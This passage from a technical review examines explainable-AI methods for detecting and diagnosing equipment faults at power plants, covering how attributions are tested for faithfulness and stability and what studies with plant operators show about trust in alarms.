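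The network diagnosed 99.98% of the test data correctly, and a network with the measurements in random order did equally well. Arranging the measurements did not improve accuracy on this easy task, but it concentrated the relevance on fewer measurements, which makes an explanation easier to read.

The team also compared three tracing methods by replacing the ten measurements each ranked most relevant with normal values, one after another, and measuring how much the network's performance fell. Relevance propagation scored 9.38, Grad-CAM 9.60 and plain gradients 9.96. Lower scores are better, and 10 would apparently mean no effect. Replacing even the best method's top ten measurements therefore made only a modest difference, which suggests that the network also used many others.

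The raw results often included systems with no obvious connection to the event. To remove these, the researchers built a map of how water, steam, heat and electricity flow between the 30 systems. For each diagnosis, the software follows the possible consequences along branches of this map. It adds up the relevance of the systems on each branch, keeps the branch with the highest total and hides the rest. The operator sees the remaining systems in red on a plant diagram and can click on one to see its recent measurements.

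For a leaking steam-generator tube, the three main systems in the raw explanation were the steam generator, a feedwater heater and the essential service water system. The software removed the service water system, which lay outside the chosen branch, and displayed the pressuriser instead. The edited explanation makes more sense to an operator but is less faithful to the network. If the network had used the service water system, perhaps because of a coincidence in the simulations, the display would hide a flaw that a developer needs to find.

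A wrong diagnosis could also look convincing. The software chooses the branch from the consequences of whatever event the network has diagnosed, so the operator would see a physically sensible path for the wrong event. Adding up relevance also favours longer branches, since each system added to a branch can raise the total but never lower it. A plant could reduce these risks by keeping the unfiltered relevance available to engineers. The researchers say the display still needs a usability evaluation.

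### Attention weights in a research reactor

Some networks contain an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give to different inputs or points in time. These weights are part of the network's calculation, so they can be read without a separate explanation method, but their meaning isn't always obvious.

In *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) added two sets of attention weights to an autoencoder because errors spread between sensors in an ordinary autoencoder. They trained it on data from ten operating runs of Purdue University's research reactor, using four radiation monitors and two measurements of reactor power. They tested it on 300 seconds of normal data to which they had added artificial drifts and spikes.

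When a monitor drifted, the network gave it a higher weight in the set that compares sensors and a lower weight in the set that compares moments (about 0.145, against 0.17 for the others). An operator would have to know that a high number in one chart and a low number in the other both indicate a fault. The sensor weights also did not reflect how long each fault lasted. In one 20-second window, a monitor whose readings were altered for four seconds received a weight of 1.62, while one altered for about ten seconds received 1.17.

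The moment weights were more useful. They located the start of a 50-second spike to within three seconds and its end to within two. The network also classified a slightly high radiation reading at the reactor pool as normal when reactor power was high, but as abnormal when it was not. A fixed alarm limit could not have made that distinction. A simple regression of pool radiation on reactor power might have, but Vasili and colleagues did not test one.

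### What each method gives a technician

The last column of the table shows an invented example of the answer each method might give for a pump motor that is overheating because of a clogged air intake.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Answer for the motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction error | A trained autoencoder | A score for every sensor | "Stator, bearing and air temperatures all look wrong" |
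| ARCANA | An autoencoder, a value for α, and a search for each alarm | Shares for a few sensors | "Mainly the stator temperature" |
| Counterfactual | A detector with an alarm threshold, and limits on what may change | Altered signals that clear the alarm | "No alarm if the stator had levelled off at 170°F" |
| Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, Grad-CAM | Access to the network's internal calculation, and in some cases a baseline | Relevance of each input or part of a signal | "The rise since Tuesday raised the score most" |
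| Attention | A network built with attention | Weights for sensors and moments | "Unusual weight on the stator since Tuesday" |

The clogged intake does not appear in any of these answers. An engineer has to infer it, or record a fault signature in advance, such as a rule to check the intake screens when the stator is hot but the load and air temperature are normal. *Autoencoder Based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) uses an autoencoder to detect and locate the fault, and expert knowledge to find its cause.

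A plant could therefore use an opaque network to detect faults and a readable table of signatures to diagnose them. Engineers can write such a table from their knowledge of the equipment, even for faults that have never occurred at the plant. The diagnosis would still depend on the ranking. If an error in one thermometer had spread to the others, a technician using the table could go to the wrong part, even though the explanation was easy to read.

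## Tests of whether explanations are right

An explanation of a fault prediction can match the model's calculation, identify the physical cause of the fault, and stay the same when nothing important has changed. Each property needs its own test, because an explanation can have one without the others. For example, if a model has learned that intakes clog in July, an explanation that names the week of the year matches the model's calculation but doesn't identify the physical cause. A program that named the stator as the cause of every fault would give stable explanations, but most of them would be wrong.

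| Property | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Replace the highest-ranked inputs with normal values and see how much the output changes | The new values may form a combination the plant could never produce |
| Physical cause | Explain faults whose cause the researchers know, usually because they created them | The data may not include the sensor nearest the cause |
| Stability | Add noise, draw a new sample or retrain the model, then explain again | An explanation can be stable and wrong |

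### Matching the model

A removal test needs to compare the top-ranked sensors with randomly chosen ones. Suppose that replacing the readings from the three top-ranked sensors lowers a fault score from 0.80 to 0.30, while replacing those from three random sensors lowers it only to 0.75. The ranking then contains information about which sensors the model relies on. If both replacements lowered the score to 0.70, the ranking would contain very little of this information.

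*LiteInception* (2026), a study of faults in light aircraft, checks whether attribution methods agree before testing the result with noise. It applies four methods to 30 correctly diagnosed examples of each fault and keeps only the sensors that all four rank in the top five. If 20 sensors were ranked at random, a given sensor would appear in all four lists about 0.4% of the time, so agreement is rarely due to chance. But methods that share an assumption, such as the same baseline, can agree on the wrong sensor. The check also leaves out incorrect diagnoses, the cases in which an operator most needs a reliable explanation.

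Some measures of faithfulness test less than their names suggest. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* calculates the "fidelity" of SHAP values as

1 − (mean squared gap between the model's output and the sum of the baseline and shares) / (variance of the output)

A fidelity score of 1 means the shares always add up to the output. In the earlier pump example, the water temperature received 0.50 and the motor current 0.20. Swapping the two shares would make the explanation wrong, but the sum and the score would stay the same.

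### Faults with a known cause

Real machines seldom come with a record of what a correct explanation should contain, so *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) uses simulated vibration in which two repeating impacts define each condition of the machine. Even this doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful to the network, because the network may need only one of the two impacts to recognise a fault. An explanation that named both would then describe the fault correctly but be wrong about how the network recognised it.

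In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026), Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues compared SHAP with integrated gradients on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. They applied both methods to the same recurrent network and averaged the attributions over the first 100 samples after each fault began. The simulation's designers specified where most of the faults occur, so the researchers could check whether the top-ranked measurements came from the right part of the plant.

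The methods mostly agreed. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water fluctuated, both gave by far the highest scores to the reactor temperature and the cooling valve. When the plant lost one of its feeds, both identified the valve for that feed. They differed on four of the 20 faults, including one in which the chemical mix of a feed stream varied. The table gives the normalised scores for that fault.

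| Measurement | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling-water temperature | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Reactor cooling valve | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Compressor work | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling-water temperature | −0.24 | 2.28 |
| Composition of the reactor feed (highest of six) | 0.43 | 0.09 |

Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP was more informative here because its top two measurements had moved further from normal. But how far a measurement moved describes the plant and doesn't show whether the network relied on it. Neither method attributed much of the prediction to the composition measurements, which are the closest to the cause.

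Agreement between the methods is also less informative than it seems, because the plant's control system counteracts most disturbances through the reactor, so the same three reactor measurements rank high for many different faults. An operator who saw these rankings would know that the reactor was involved but not why. Gravanis and colleagues judged the rankings by eye and did not run a removal test, so their study does not show which method matched the network better.

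In two recent studies of nuclear reactor signals, researchers falsified some of the signals themselves, so they could check the explanations against a known answer. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025), falsified signals had clearly negative SHAP contributions to the detector's error, while genuine signals had contributions near zero. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) replaced live signals with old recordings and found that each signal's share of the total contribution shrank as the number of falsified signals grew. This could matter for a display that hides small contributions. With a 10% cutoff, it would hide all of eleven falsified signals with equal shares.

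A falsified signal is an easy case because the abnormal reading is itself the cause. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) includes harder cases from an experimental rooftop heating and cooling unit. The faults were a biased air thermometer, a stuck outdoor-air damper and a wrong setpoint, each tested in four seasons and at four levels of severity. The normal day used for comparison had different weather, so a method could wrongly identify the outdoor temperature as the cause when the damper was stuck. The analysis also starts about seven hours after the fault begins, when its effects may have reached other sensors. In two other cases in the study, both from water plants, the true cause was not among the measurements evaluated, so no ranking could have been right. A clogged air intake that no sensor measures would pose the same problem.

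### Similar errors, different physics

Attributions can also help test the model itself. Letzgus and Müller (2023), in *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve*, examined models that predict a turbine's output from wind speed, air density and turbulence. Operators compare such predictions with actual output to find underperforming turbines. The data covered two years at four of EDP's 2-megawatt turbines.

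With a full year of training data, the average error was 33.6 kW for a large neural network and 36.6 kW for a linear regression fitted separately to six ranges of wind speed. The 3 kW gap is 0.15% of the turbine's capacity, so the regression, which is more readable, was only slightly less accurate.

Letzgus and Müller calculated attributions for each trained model and for a simple physical formula, then correlated the two. They found that models with similar errors had learned different relations. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, and they differed even between some networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Most models matched the formula well for wind speed, but the average correlation was 0.82 for air density and only 0.56 for turbulence.

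These differences mattered when models had little training data. Letzgus and Müller trained models on periods of two weeks to three months and tested them on a whole year. The usual check, a model's error on held-back data from its training period, correlated only weakly with its error over the year (0.26). Agreement with the physical formula correlated more strongly (−0.63), and models that agreed more closely with it tended to make smaller errors. Squaring the correlations suggests that agreement accounted for about 40% of the variation in the year's errors, and the usual check for about 7%.

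The comparison is limited because its many models used data from only four turbines and so were far from independent. The physical formula is also crude. The models departed from it most on the two turbines where machine learning improved on it most, and some of those departures were probably correct. Poor agreement with the formula is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

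The study also measured how much accuracy networks lose when they are trained to follow more sensible physics. On one turbine, the most accurate network had an error of 34.4 kW and an agreement of 0.90. Constraining the training raised agreement to as much as 0.965, and some of the constrained networks had errors of around 35 kW, less than 2% higher than the most accurate network's.

Letzgus and Müller then tested whether attributions could recover a known loss of power. They added artificial yaw misalignment, in which the rotor does not face squarely into the wind. The attributions came close to the true loss when the baseline was a correctly aligned turbine in typical conditions at the same wind speed, but not when it was an average reading, the usual choice.

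In one February reading, a badly misaligned turbine produced about 40 kW more than its power curve predicted because favourable air conditions more than offset the loss. In a September reading, it produced about 100 kW less than predicted, mostly because of the weather. An operator who looked only at output would have missed the misalignment in February and sent a technician in September.

### Repeating the explanation

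Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Explainable AI Methods in Asset Failure Prediction*, tested the stability of explanations on simulated aircraft engines. They trained five types of model to predict how many flights an engine had left, with no engine in both the training and test data. The errors were almost equal, from 14.8 flights for boosted trees to 15.4 for an explainable boosting machine, the additive model with one readable curve per sensor. They then explained predictions for ten engines using SHAP, LIME and the additive model's own contributions.

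Their stability measure takes all the readings close to a given one and finds the largest value of

distance between explanations / distance between readings

A low value means that similar readings get similar explanations. SHAP did best, while LIME's explanations fluctuated in the middle of an engine's decline, when a warning would be most useful. The additive model's explanations were also less stable than SHAP's explanations of the opaque models.

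That last result doesn't mean SHAP's explanations are more accurate, because the additive model's contributions are faithful by design. Suppose the model's curve for stator temperature steps from +1 to +3 at 180°F. Readings of 179.9°F and 180.1°F then get contributions that differ by 2 across 0.2°F, so the stability measure comes to 10. A smoother explanation would score better but would misrepresent the model. If the step makes no physical sense, the model needs correcting.

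Jakubowski and colleagues also measured how closely different explanations of the same reading agreed. SHAP explanations of two models, boosted trees and a random forest, agreed more closely than SHAP and LIME explanations of a single model. The choice of explanation method can therefore affect the explanation more than the choice of model does. SHAP and LIME measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong, but an operator who sees only one can't tell whether the other would rank the sensors differently.

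### Two thermometers on one motor

Correlated sensors make all of these tests harder. Suppose a motor has two thermometers, A and B, on its stator. Both normally read 165°F and now read 190°F. The table shows three invented linear models, each of which also gives the motor current a share of 0.30.

| | Weight of A, per °F | Weight of B, per °F | Share of A | Share of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
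| Model 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Thermometer A |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | Thermometer B |
| Model 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Motor current |

The models make identical predictions as long as the thermometers agree, so no test of accuracy on normal records could tell them apart. Retraining could replace Model 1 with Model 2 and shift the credit from one thermometer to the other. In Model 3, heat still matters more than current, but it no longer ranks first because its importance is split between two sensors.

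The difference matters if thermometer A drifts upwards by 10°F, because the fault score then rises by 0.20 in Model 1, by 0.10 in Model 3 and not at all in Model 2. An engineer who wants to know whether the model depends on thermometer A needs the shares in the table.

Some versions of SHAP would give different shares. If the software estimates a missing reading from the others, it can infer A from B and will assign each thermometer 0.25 even in Model 1, which never uses B. *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (Southam, Fan and Li, 2026), a study of wind-power forecasting, distinguishes explanations that are "true to the data", like this one, from those that are "true to the model". Varying each sensor independently keeps the explanation true to the model, but it tests impossible combinations, such as 190°F on one thermometer and 165°F on the other. *Conditional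 Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues that such combinations make explanations unreliable. Its method preserves the relations between sensors and identified causes more accurately on a water-treatment benchmark.

A simpler remedy is to add up the shares of related sensors. Southam and colleagues cite a study of Warsaw's district heating network that grouped its temperature measurements this way. In the motor example, heat would rank first in all three models with a total share of 0.50, but that total would not show which thermometer each model relies on.

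Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if retraining can change which of two sensors a model credits more, no ranking of individual sensors by their importance across all readings can meet three conditions at once. The ranking should follow each model's own attributions, stay the same when the model is retrained, and contain no ties. Suppose retraining can produce both Model 1, which gives more credit to thermometer A, and Model 2, which gives more credit to thermometer B. A ranking without ties must put one thermometer above the other, say A above B. To be stable, it must also put A above B for Model 2, which contradicts that model's attributions.

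The proof assumes only that retraining can reverse the order of the two sensors. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, so this is common in practice. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models made reversals rare, and nearly identical sensors then tie. But the average describes what such models usually do, and the one installed at the plant could still depend entirely on thermometer A.

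### What a share cannot reveal

Attributions have a further limit that does not depend on correlated sensors. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

- The shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's share depends only on its own function.

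The theorem concerns whether a user can work out from the shares how the model would respond to a small change in one input. It assumes that the input varies continuously around the present reading and that some baseline values lie outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the behaviour in question near the reading with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

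Take two possible behaviours, a fault score that rises with temperature near the present reading and one that falls. Whatever rule the user applies to the shares,

guaranteed success rate on rising models + guaranteed success rate on falling models ≤ 100%

Tossing a coin achieves the same total, with 50% on each.

For example, two models might predict faults from bearing temperature alone. Both give a fault score of 0.10 at the baseline of 150°F and 0.80 at the bearing's current 180°F, so an explanation of either score must attribute the 0.70 difference to temperature. The first model's score rises steadily through 180°F, while the second's peaks at 175°F and then falls. Cooling the bearing by one degree would therefore lower the first model's score and raise the second's.

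The theorem concerns the worst case, and it does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear. Trained networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables.

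An engineer who wants to know the effect of a small change can run the model at 179°F and 181°F and compare the scores.

### Using explanations to catch errors

If wrong diagnoses have unusual explanations, a second model could learn to detect them from those explanations. Shin and Lee (2024) tried this in *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI*, using a convolutional network that identifies 15 abnormal events in a simulated nuclear plant. They used relevance propagation to calculate how much each of 391 measurements contributed to a diagnosis, then trained boosted trees to classify whether the pattern of contributions fit the diagnosed event.

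Shin and Lee needed examples of bad explanations to train the trees, so they calculated the relevance for the event the network ranked second and labelled it as wrong. They tested the system on data with 5% noise, whereas half the training data had 1% noise and the rest had none. The network diagnosed 85.8% of the test data correctly and made 5,755 errors. The trees flagged 88% of those errors and 3% of the correct diagnoses.

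About 82% of the flagged diagnoses were therefore wrong, compared with only 2% of those that passed. The 82% figure depends heavily on how often the network errs. If the network were 99% accurate and the trees performed as well as before, only about 22% of flagged diagnoses would be wrong. *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI* (Shin, Bae and Lee, 2025) describes a later version that caught about 80% of errors in its own simulator tests.

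Shin and Lee did not check whether the network's own confidence would have caught the same errors. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, using photographs of electronic parts. They focused on missed defects, which correspond to missed faults in a plant.

Their method compares two heat maps of each part that the network has passed. One shows what supports a particular verdict, and the other shows any feature that stands out from the background. If the two overlap strongly on evidence for a defect, the software marks the part as suspicious. Another version first alters the photograph slightly to make possible defects more prominent.

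| Check on parts the network had passed | Missed defects caught, of 19 | Good parts flagged, of 887 | Share of flags that were defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence below 95% | 2 | 13 | 13% |
| Overlap of heat maps | 10 | 64 | 14% |
| Overlap after altering the photograph | 17 | 468 | 4% |

The heat maps caught five times as many defects as the confidence check, but they also flagged about five times as many parts. A stricter confidence threshold would have flagged more parts and might have caught more defects, so a fair comparison would have both methods flag the same number of parts. With another network, the altered photographs exposed all 14 missed defects, but inspectors would have had to re-examine 72% of the parts that the network had passed.

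### Readings unlike the training data

The Idaho team's distance warning is meant for conditions that the training data did not cover. To test it, Walker and colleagues used three and a half years of records from a pump motor at a nuclear plant. They trained models to predict the stator temperature using only hours when the water warmed by 15°F or less, then tested the models on 972 hours when it warmed by more.

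The table compares the random forest's results, given earlier, with those of three other models. It shows how often each model's 95% interval contained the true temperature at different distances from the training data, measured in standard deviations.

| Model | Distance below 5 | Distance above 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 43% | 4% |
| Support vector model, linear | 35% | 12% |
| Support vector model, polynomial | 53% | 100% |
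| Support vector model, radial | 18% | 0% |

The polynomial model scored 100%, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. The radial model seemed to return a default value for inputs far from the training data, yet its intervals there were still fairly narrow. The random forest can't predict a temperature higher than any in its training data, because it averages temperatures from that data.

SHAP would not have exposed these errors, because its shares add up whether the prediction is right or wrong. A warning of unfamiliar data may therefore be more useful than an attribution, because an operator can use it to judge whether to rely on the prediction at all. The software can produce this warning without any examples of faults. The distance measure also identifies the input furthest from the training data, so staff can compare that input with a gauge.

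A warning that readings are unfamiliar could appear just when a diagnosis is correct and urgent, because faults often produce unfamiliar readings. For example, a large rise in water temperature is a main symptom of a fouled condenser. The warning would also miss errors on familiar-looking data, but checks based on explanations might catch those errors.

It is also unclear how often such a warning would appear needlessly. Walker and colleagues report that an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data, flagged 94% of the test readings as outliers. But all of those readings were unfamiliar by design, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A plant could measure the rate of needless warnings on a year of ordinary records before deciding how staff should respond to them.

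## Studies with operators and maintenance staff

An explanation can be faithful and stable, and point to the right sensor, without changing what plant staff do. It can also do harm if it leads them to act on a false alarm or dismiss a true one. To find out which happens, researchers have to observe people making decisions with and without explanations. Most studies at energy plants have instead asked staff for their opinion of a display.

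### Interviews at a coal plant

Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, interviewed five operators from the Boxberg coal plant in Germany in September 2023. The team, which included staff from the automation company ABB and the plant's owner, LEAG, had trained an autoencoder on data from a 900-megawatt unit and built a dashboard to explain the anomalies it found. The operators ranged from trainees with a few months' experience to people who had worked at the plant since it opened. They saw a demonstration during a training day and then gave individual interviews of about 15 minutes.

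The operators rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). All five gave their highest rating to a ring-shaped chart showing how much each sensor contributed to the anomaly, which the software calculates from the reproduction errors. They said the chart would help them decide where to send a field operator to inspect the equipment.

The operators also liked a graph that compares a sensor's actual readings with its expected ones. Boxberg's existing screens don't show a sensor's limits beside its trend, so operators have to look the limits up in the control system. They valued a list of related alarms too, because it saved them a search. Dix and colleagues had doubted that the list would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm. Much of the benefit of these two features comes from putting scattered information on one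 screen, which a plant could also do with a readable model or without machine learning.

The expected readings are the autoencoder's reconstruction of the actual ones. If a faulty sensor distorts the reconstruction of neighbouring sensors' readings, the graph will show a healthy sensor departing from a "normal" line that is wrong. The operators could not have noticed this in a short demonstration, so their ratings are evidence of what they would like to see, not of whether the graph is correct.

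All five wanted the software to alert them but never to intervene by itself. They wanted to judge whether an anomaly was real before anyone acted, and one field operator pointed out that a person standing beside an engine can hear a strange noise that nobody in the control room can.

Their main worry was the feedback buttons, which let operators confirm an anomaly or object to it. Some feared that "chronic dissenters" would object to everything, and that the system would then stop showing true anomalies. If developers retrained the autoencoder on rejected anomalies, it could learn to reproduce a real fault as normal behaviour and raise no alarm the next time that kind of fault occurred. A plant could reduce the risk by waiting for an inspection or a repair record before changing the training data.

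After the interviews, the team added a short written summary based on a fixed template. It describes an anomaly score as "very high" if the score is above the 75th percentile. If that percentile is calculated only from the scores of anomalies, a quarter of anomalies will be labelled "very high" however mild they are.

The dashboard ran on stored data, and nobody had to make decisions with it. Its stated purpose is to help operators tell real faults from false alarms. The researchers could have tested this using their ten years of records from the unit, by showing operators a mixture of both and counting how many cases the operators judged correctly with and without the ring chart.

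### Opinions of the Salem interface

Walker and colleagues demonstrated a reduced version of their pump-diagnosis screen at a nuclear instrumentation conference in 2023 and collected 32 questionnaires. The table combines "agree" with "strongly agree", and "disagree" with "strongly disagree".

| Statement | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen gave enough information to trust the recommendation | 0 | 5 | 27 |
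| The explanation figure made me comfortable with the recommendation | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| I would make decisions without fully understanding the algorithm | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| I would trust the model over my own contrary conclusion | 9 | 16 | 7 |

The statements are paraphrases. Nobody saw the screen without the explanation figure, so the 28 people who found the figure reassuring may have been just as comfortable with the recommendation alone. The respondents' experience with machine learning made little difference to their answers. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and probably did not include the diagnostics operators they designed the software for.

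Of the 27 people who said they had enough information to trust a recommendation, at least 16 did not agree that they would decide without fully understanding the algorithm. This gives little support to the conclusion in the report's executive summary that people with enough information would probably be comfortable acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm. The conclusion relies on a correlation of 0.60 between the two answers, which means that people who rated one statement higher tended to rate the other higher. That can be true even if most of them do not agree with the second statement.

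Operators' reluctance to trust the model over their own judgement isn't necessarily a problem. Whether they should defer to the model depends on which is right more often when the two disagree, and the survey could not measure that. One respondent described a sensible policy of investigating the first disagreement closely and relying on the model more afterwards if it had been correct.

In 2024, Walker and colleagues questioned a group closer to the intended users, visitors to an innovation event for employees of Salem's owner. They asked what was missing from the screen and what was unnecessary. The most common answer was that nothing was missing, but some visitors wanted the normal range of each reading, vibration data or the time left before failure. Neither SHAP nor LIME would supply this extra information about the pump. Of the 22 people who commented on unnecessary content, 17 said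 there was none.

Walker and colleagues infer that more information is generally better, but the visitors had watched a demonstration of two to five minutes and had not had to find anything on the screen themselves. In a longer study with seven people who had some experience of maintenance work or its software, two found the diagnostic information unclear because it was complex, and four considered the shaded band around the forecast unnecessary. One of the seven could not correctly identify the model's current diagnosis when asked.

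Most of those seven said they used the table of feature attributions to verify the diagnosis. Walker and colleagues welcome this as the intended use, but it is weak verification because wrong diagnoses come with attributions too. An engineer who knows the symptoms of fouling might notice an implausible ranking, but checking only that the table contains high values for "fouling" confirms nothing about the pump. Following the group's own principle, "trust but verify", would require other evidence as well.

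### Twelve maintenance decisions

An earlier version of the screen had the opposite effect on two people. In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues showed each of them six cases with the model's diagnosis, its confidence, the main plant readings and a ranking of the inputs by importance. The participants had to recommend either clearing the waterbox or delaying the work to gather more information.

| Model's diagnosis | Confidence | Participant A | Participant B |
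|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Low, medium and high | Delay in all three | Delay in all three |
| Fouling | Low (50–70%) | Delay | Delay |
| Fouling | Medium (71–90%) | Delay | Delay |
| Fouling | High (over 90%) | Delay | Act |

The participants chose to act in only one of the six cases where the model diagnosed fouling, although the researchers had expected them to act in four. This was partly because some explanations made them more sceptical by giving high importance to the temperatures of the stator and the two motor bearings, which the participants did not consider useful for diagnosing fouling. They also wanted to see trends and the expected motor current so that they could work through the diagnosis in their usual way.

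The staff's scepticism may have been justified, since the model could have been using the outboard bearing's temperature as a proxy for the season. If so, the explanation usefully exposed a weakness in the model. But if the model was right about the fouling, the same explanation led staff to leave a blocked waterbox in service. The study did not check the staff's decisions against the pump's true condition, so it cannot show which happened.

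The study also had no version without the ranking, and two cautious people might have delayed anyway. Delaying to check further is a reasonable response to most pump alarms, and it was also the expected response to every confident "healthy" diagnosis, so half of the cases revealed little about trust. Agarwal and colleagues also found that participants accepted the model mainly when it matched their own view of the readings, and asked whether the participants were "trusting the model or their own minds".

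The two Idaho studies show that attributions can either reassure people or put them off, even with the same kind of display and the same kind of fault. The studies are too small and too different to show how often each reaction occurs. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as the earlier calculation did, that explanations always increase the share of true alarms that people act on.

### The test that Idaho proposed

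In 2023, Walker and colleagues designed a controlled comparison. Each participant would judge 12 cases of possible fouling, some on a screen with the model's recommendation and some on an otherwise identical screen without it. The researchers would vary the order to cancel out learning effects. Participants would choose to perform or delay maintenance, then rate their confidence from one to ten, and the researchers would record their speed and accuracy.

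Walker and colleagues still described the test as a proposal a year later, in September 2024, when they asked visitors to the innovation event whether it should take priority over a second experiment. Five people chose the test and seven chose the second experiment. No results appear to have been published for either. The group's colleagues at the laboratory have since also turned to language models. A conference programme from the American Nuclear Society lists their heuristic evaluation of a chatbot for predictive maintenance, a method in which reviewers check a design against a list of usability principles.

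The first experiment would measure what the alarm adds, because the two screens differ only in the recommendation. Even a successful result would leave the value of explanations open. The second proposal would address explanations by comparing a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with sensor signals, and a diagnosis with both signals and explanations. Its planned outcome measure was trust, however, so an explanation that made people trust a wrong diagnosis would score well.

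The first design has a similar weakness. Its main measure was confidence, and Walker and colleagues planned to interpret higher confidence as better decision-making. They would also have combined confidence, speed and accuracy into an overall score. Someone who quickly and confidently accepted a wrong recommendation could score well on two of the three measures.

One visitor to the event suggested that it would be better for staff to enter their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. Researchers could then count how often staff change a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse. This would also stop the model's conclusion from influencing how staff first read the pump data.

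### When the advice is wrong

An experiment outside the energy industry used that arrangement. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, analysed data from 180 people recruited online, who decided whether to go ahead with a simulated Mars landing. Participants studied six charts of the planned descent, made an initial decision, saw the computer's advice and then made a final one. The advice was right 60% of the time and wrong in particular weather conditions.

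One group received only the charts and the advice. A second group first saw "task context", three screens about the spacecraft's position, the weather and the angle of entry. A third saw a one-sentence explanation beside the advice, and a fourth saw both the context and the explanation. Each person completed ten trials after practice.

| | Advice only | With context, explanation or both |
|---|---|---|
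| Correct final decisions | About 70% | About 80% |
| Mental demand | Lower | Higher |
| Time per trial | Shorter | Longer |

Someone who always followed the advice would have scored 60%. The explanation and the context improved accuracy by similar amounts, with no significant difference between them. This is direct evidence that adding an explanation to a recommendation can improve accuracy, which none of the studies at Boxberg or Salem provides.

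People with these aids still followed wrong advice roughly 40% of the time. The advice was wrong in 40% of trials, so this accounts for about 16 of the 20 mistakes they made per hundred trials. The explanations were part of the problem, because the researchers wrote them to support the advice whether or not it was right. When the advice was wrong, the explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the advice, so an attentive reader could have caught the error. SHAP values for a false alarm are one-sided in the same way.

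People who had only the explanation changed their decisions to match the computer somewhat more often than those who had context. Srivastava and Feigh conclude that explanations encourage reliance while context supports independent judgement. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks in the paper. The paper gives a p-value far below 0.0001 for the effect of the aids on changed decisions, but the reported test statistic (F = 3.47, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The test also covers all four groups together and does not compare explanation directly with context.

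The comparison also favoured context because the computer's advice failed in certain weather and the context screens showed the weather. That group therefore had the information it needed to learn when to distrust the computer. It also received the computer's assessment of the conditions, which was always correct. The equivalent in a plant would be a display that happened to include the cause of the model's errors, such as the season for a model that had learned to associate clogging with July. Engineers would first have to know about the weakness to choose that display.

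The data for the first two groups came from the researchers' earlier experiments, so people were not assigned to the aids entirely at random. Srivastava and Feigh also report an average time of about 3 seconds for the first group, which is hardly long enough to look at six charts. Either the unit is wrong or many people barely read the charts. Grading each chart as good or bad added more time than the context or explanation did.

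Licensed operators would probably read the charts more carefully, and they would have years of experience to judge the advice against. They might also have more reason to defer to a system that is usually right. A success rate of 60% is low for a diagnosis but not for an alarm; the precision in the earlier pump example was 16%.

### Separating judgement from willingness

The studies so far use "trust" for two things that can move independently, how readily people accept advice and how well they distinguish good advice from bad. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust* (2025) proposes a way to separate them for language models in nuclear work, and it would suit fault alarms equally well. Signal detection theory summarises the ability to discriminate as

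d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of correct alarms that staff accept, F is the share of wrong alarms they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. If staff accept correct and wrong alarms equally often, d′ is zero.

The table gives invented results for two explanations.

| | Right alarms accepted | Wrong alarms accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
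| No explanation | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Explanation A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 |
| Explanation B | 90% | 30% | 1.81 |

Both explanations raise acceptance of true alarms to 90%, and a survey would probably find that staff trusted the system more with either. But only B helps staff tell true alarms from false ones, because A makes them more willing to act on both. In the earlier pump example, which had 19 true alarms and about 100 false ones, either explanation would lead staff to respond to about four more true alarms. A would also lead them to respond to about 30 more false ones, while B would add none.

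A might still be worthwhile if a missed fault cost far more than an inspection, but the plant could get nearly the same effect more cheaply by telling staff to act on more alarms.

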